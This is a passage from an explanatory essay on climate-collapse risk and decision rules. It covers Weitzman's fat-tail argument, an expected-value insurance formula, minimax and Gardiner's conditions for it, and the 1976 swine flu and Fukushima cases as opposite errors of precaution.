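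Weitzman accepted that nobody would pay an infinite amount to avoid ruin. But once economists cap the value of avoiding it, the policy they recommend depends heavily on the cap, which can't be inferred from market prices. Nordhaus was right that the infinite result shouldn't guide policy, but Weitzman's lasting contribution was to show how much risk a reassuring average can hide. Scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity, which makes the evidence about temperature somewhat more comforting, but nobody has similarly narrowed the range for social breakdown.

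Kemp and colleagues cite Weitzman when they compare climate policy to buying insurance. The open estimate shows how much such insurance might be worth. A precaution pays for itself, counting only its effect on collapse, if:

chance of collapse × share of the risk removed × loss > cost

If collapse would destroy all income and a programme would halve the risk, the programme would be worth up to 2% of world income under the high estimate of 4%. That is more than $2 trillion a year, about what the world now spends on clean energy. Under the low estimate of 1 in 25,000, it would be worth only about $2 billion a year. This calculation leaves out deaths and treats future losses as equal to present costs. It also leaves out the benefits of cutting emissions that don't depend on how likely collapse is, such as fewer heat deaths and cleaner air.

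**Minimax** is a decision rule that doesn't use probabilities. People compare the worst possible result of each option and choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If doing little could end in global collapse and rapid emission cuts could at worst cause a long recession, minimax favours the cuts. But people can imagine a disaster for almost any option. Very rapid cuts might leave poor countries short of energy, start unrest and bring down governments, and the rule ignores whether one disaster is much less likely than another.

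The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, therefore applies the rule only when people lack reliable probabilities, care fairly little about what they could gain by taking the risk, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. He also requires the threats to be realistic. Climate policy only partly meets these conditions. The probabilities of collapse are unreliable, but poor countries could gain a great deal from cheap energy.

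### Two kinds of mistake

Governments can err by preparing for a disaster that never comes or by ignoring one that does. In 1976, after a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never arrived, and the vaccine caused a paralysing illness in about one in 100,000 recipients. The virologist Albert Sabin had come to favour stockpiling the vaccine until the disease spread, which would have kept most of the protection without the harm.

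The owners of Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant made the opposite mistake. In 2008 their engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the site, far above the height the plant was built to withstand. Managers considered the estimate too uncertain and asked for more study. A wave of about that height hit in 2011 and caused three reactors to melt down.

These cases favour precautions that people can expand, reverse or use for other purposes. Food reserves and heat-tolerant crops are useful even if harvests never fail together. Waiting to cut emissions is harder to reverse, because much of the extra carbon dioxide will stay in the air for centuries. But a policy adopted in panic can also do permanent harm, as China's one-child policy did.

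The probability of collapse also affects which precautions make sense. Someone who puts the risk of global collapse at 4% has good reason to pay for prevention, just as a homeowner buys fire insurance and a smoke alarm without expecting the house to burn down. Someone who thinks collapse is certain would do better to learn to grow food and move away from the city than to spend money trying to prevent it. If they are wrong, withholding their money and effort from prevention makes collapse slightly more likely.
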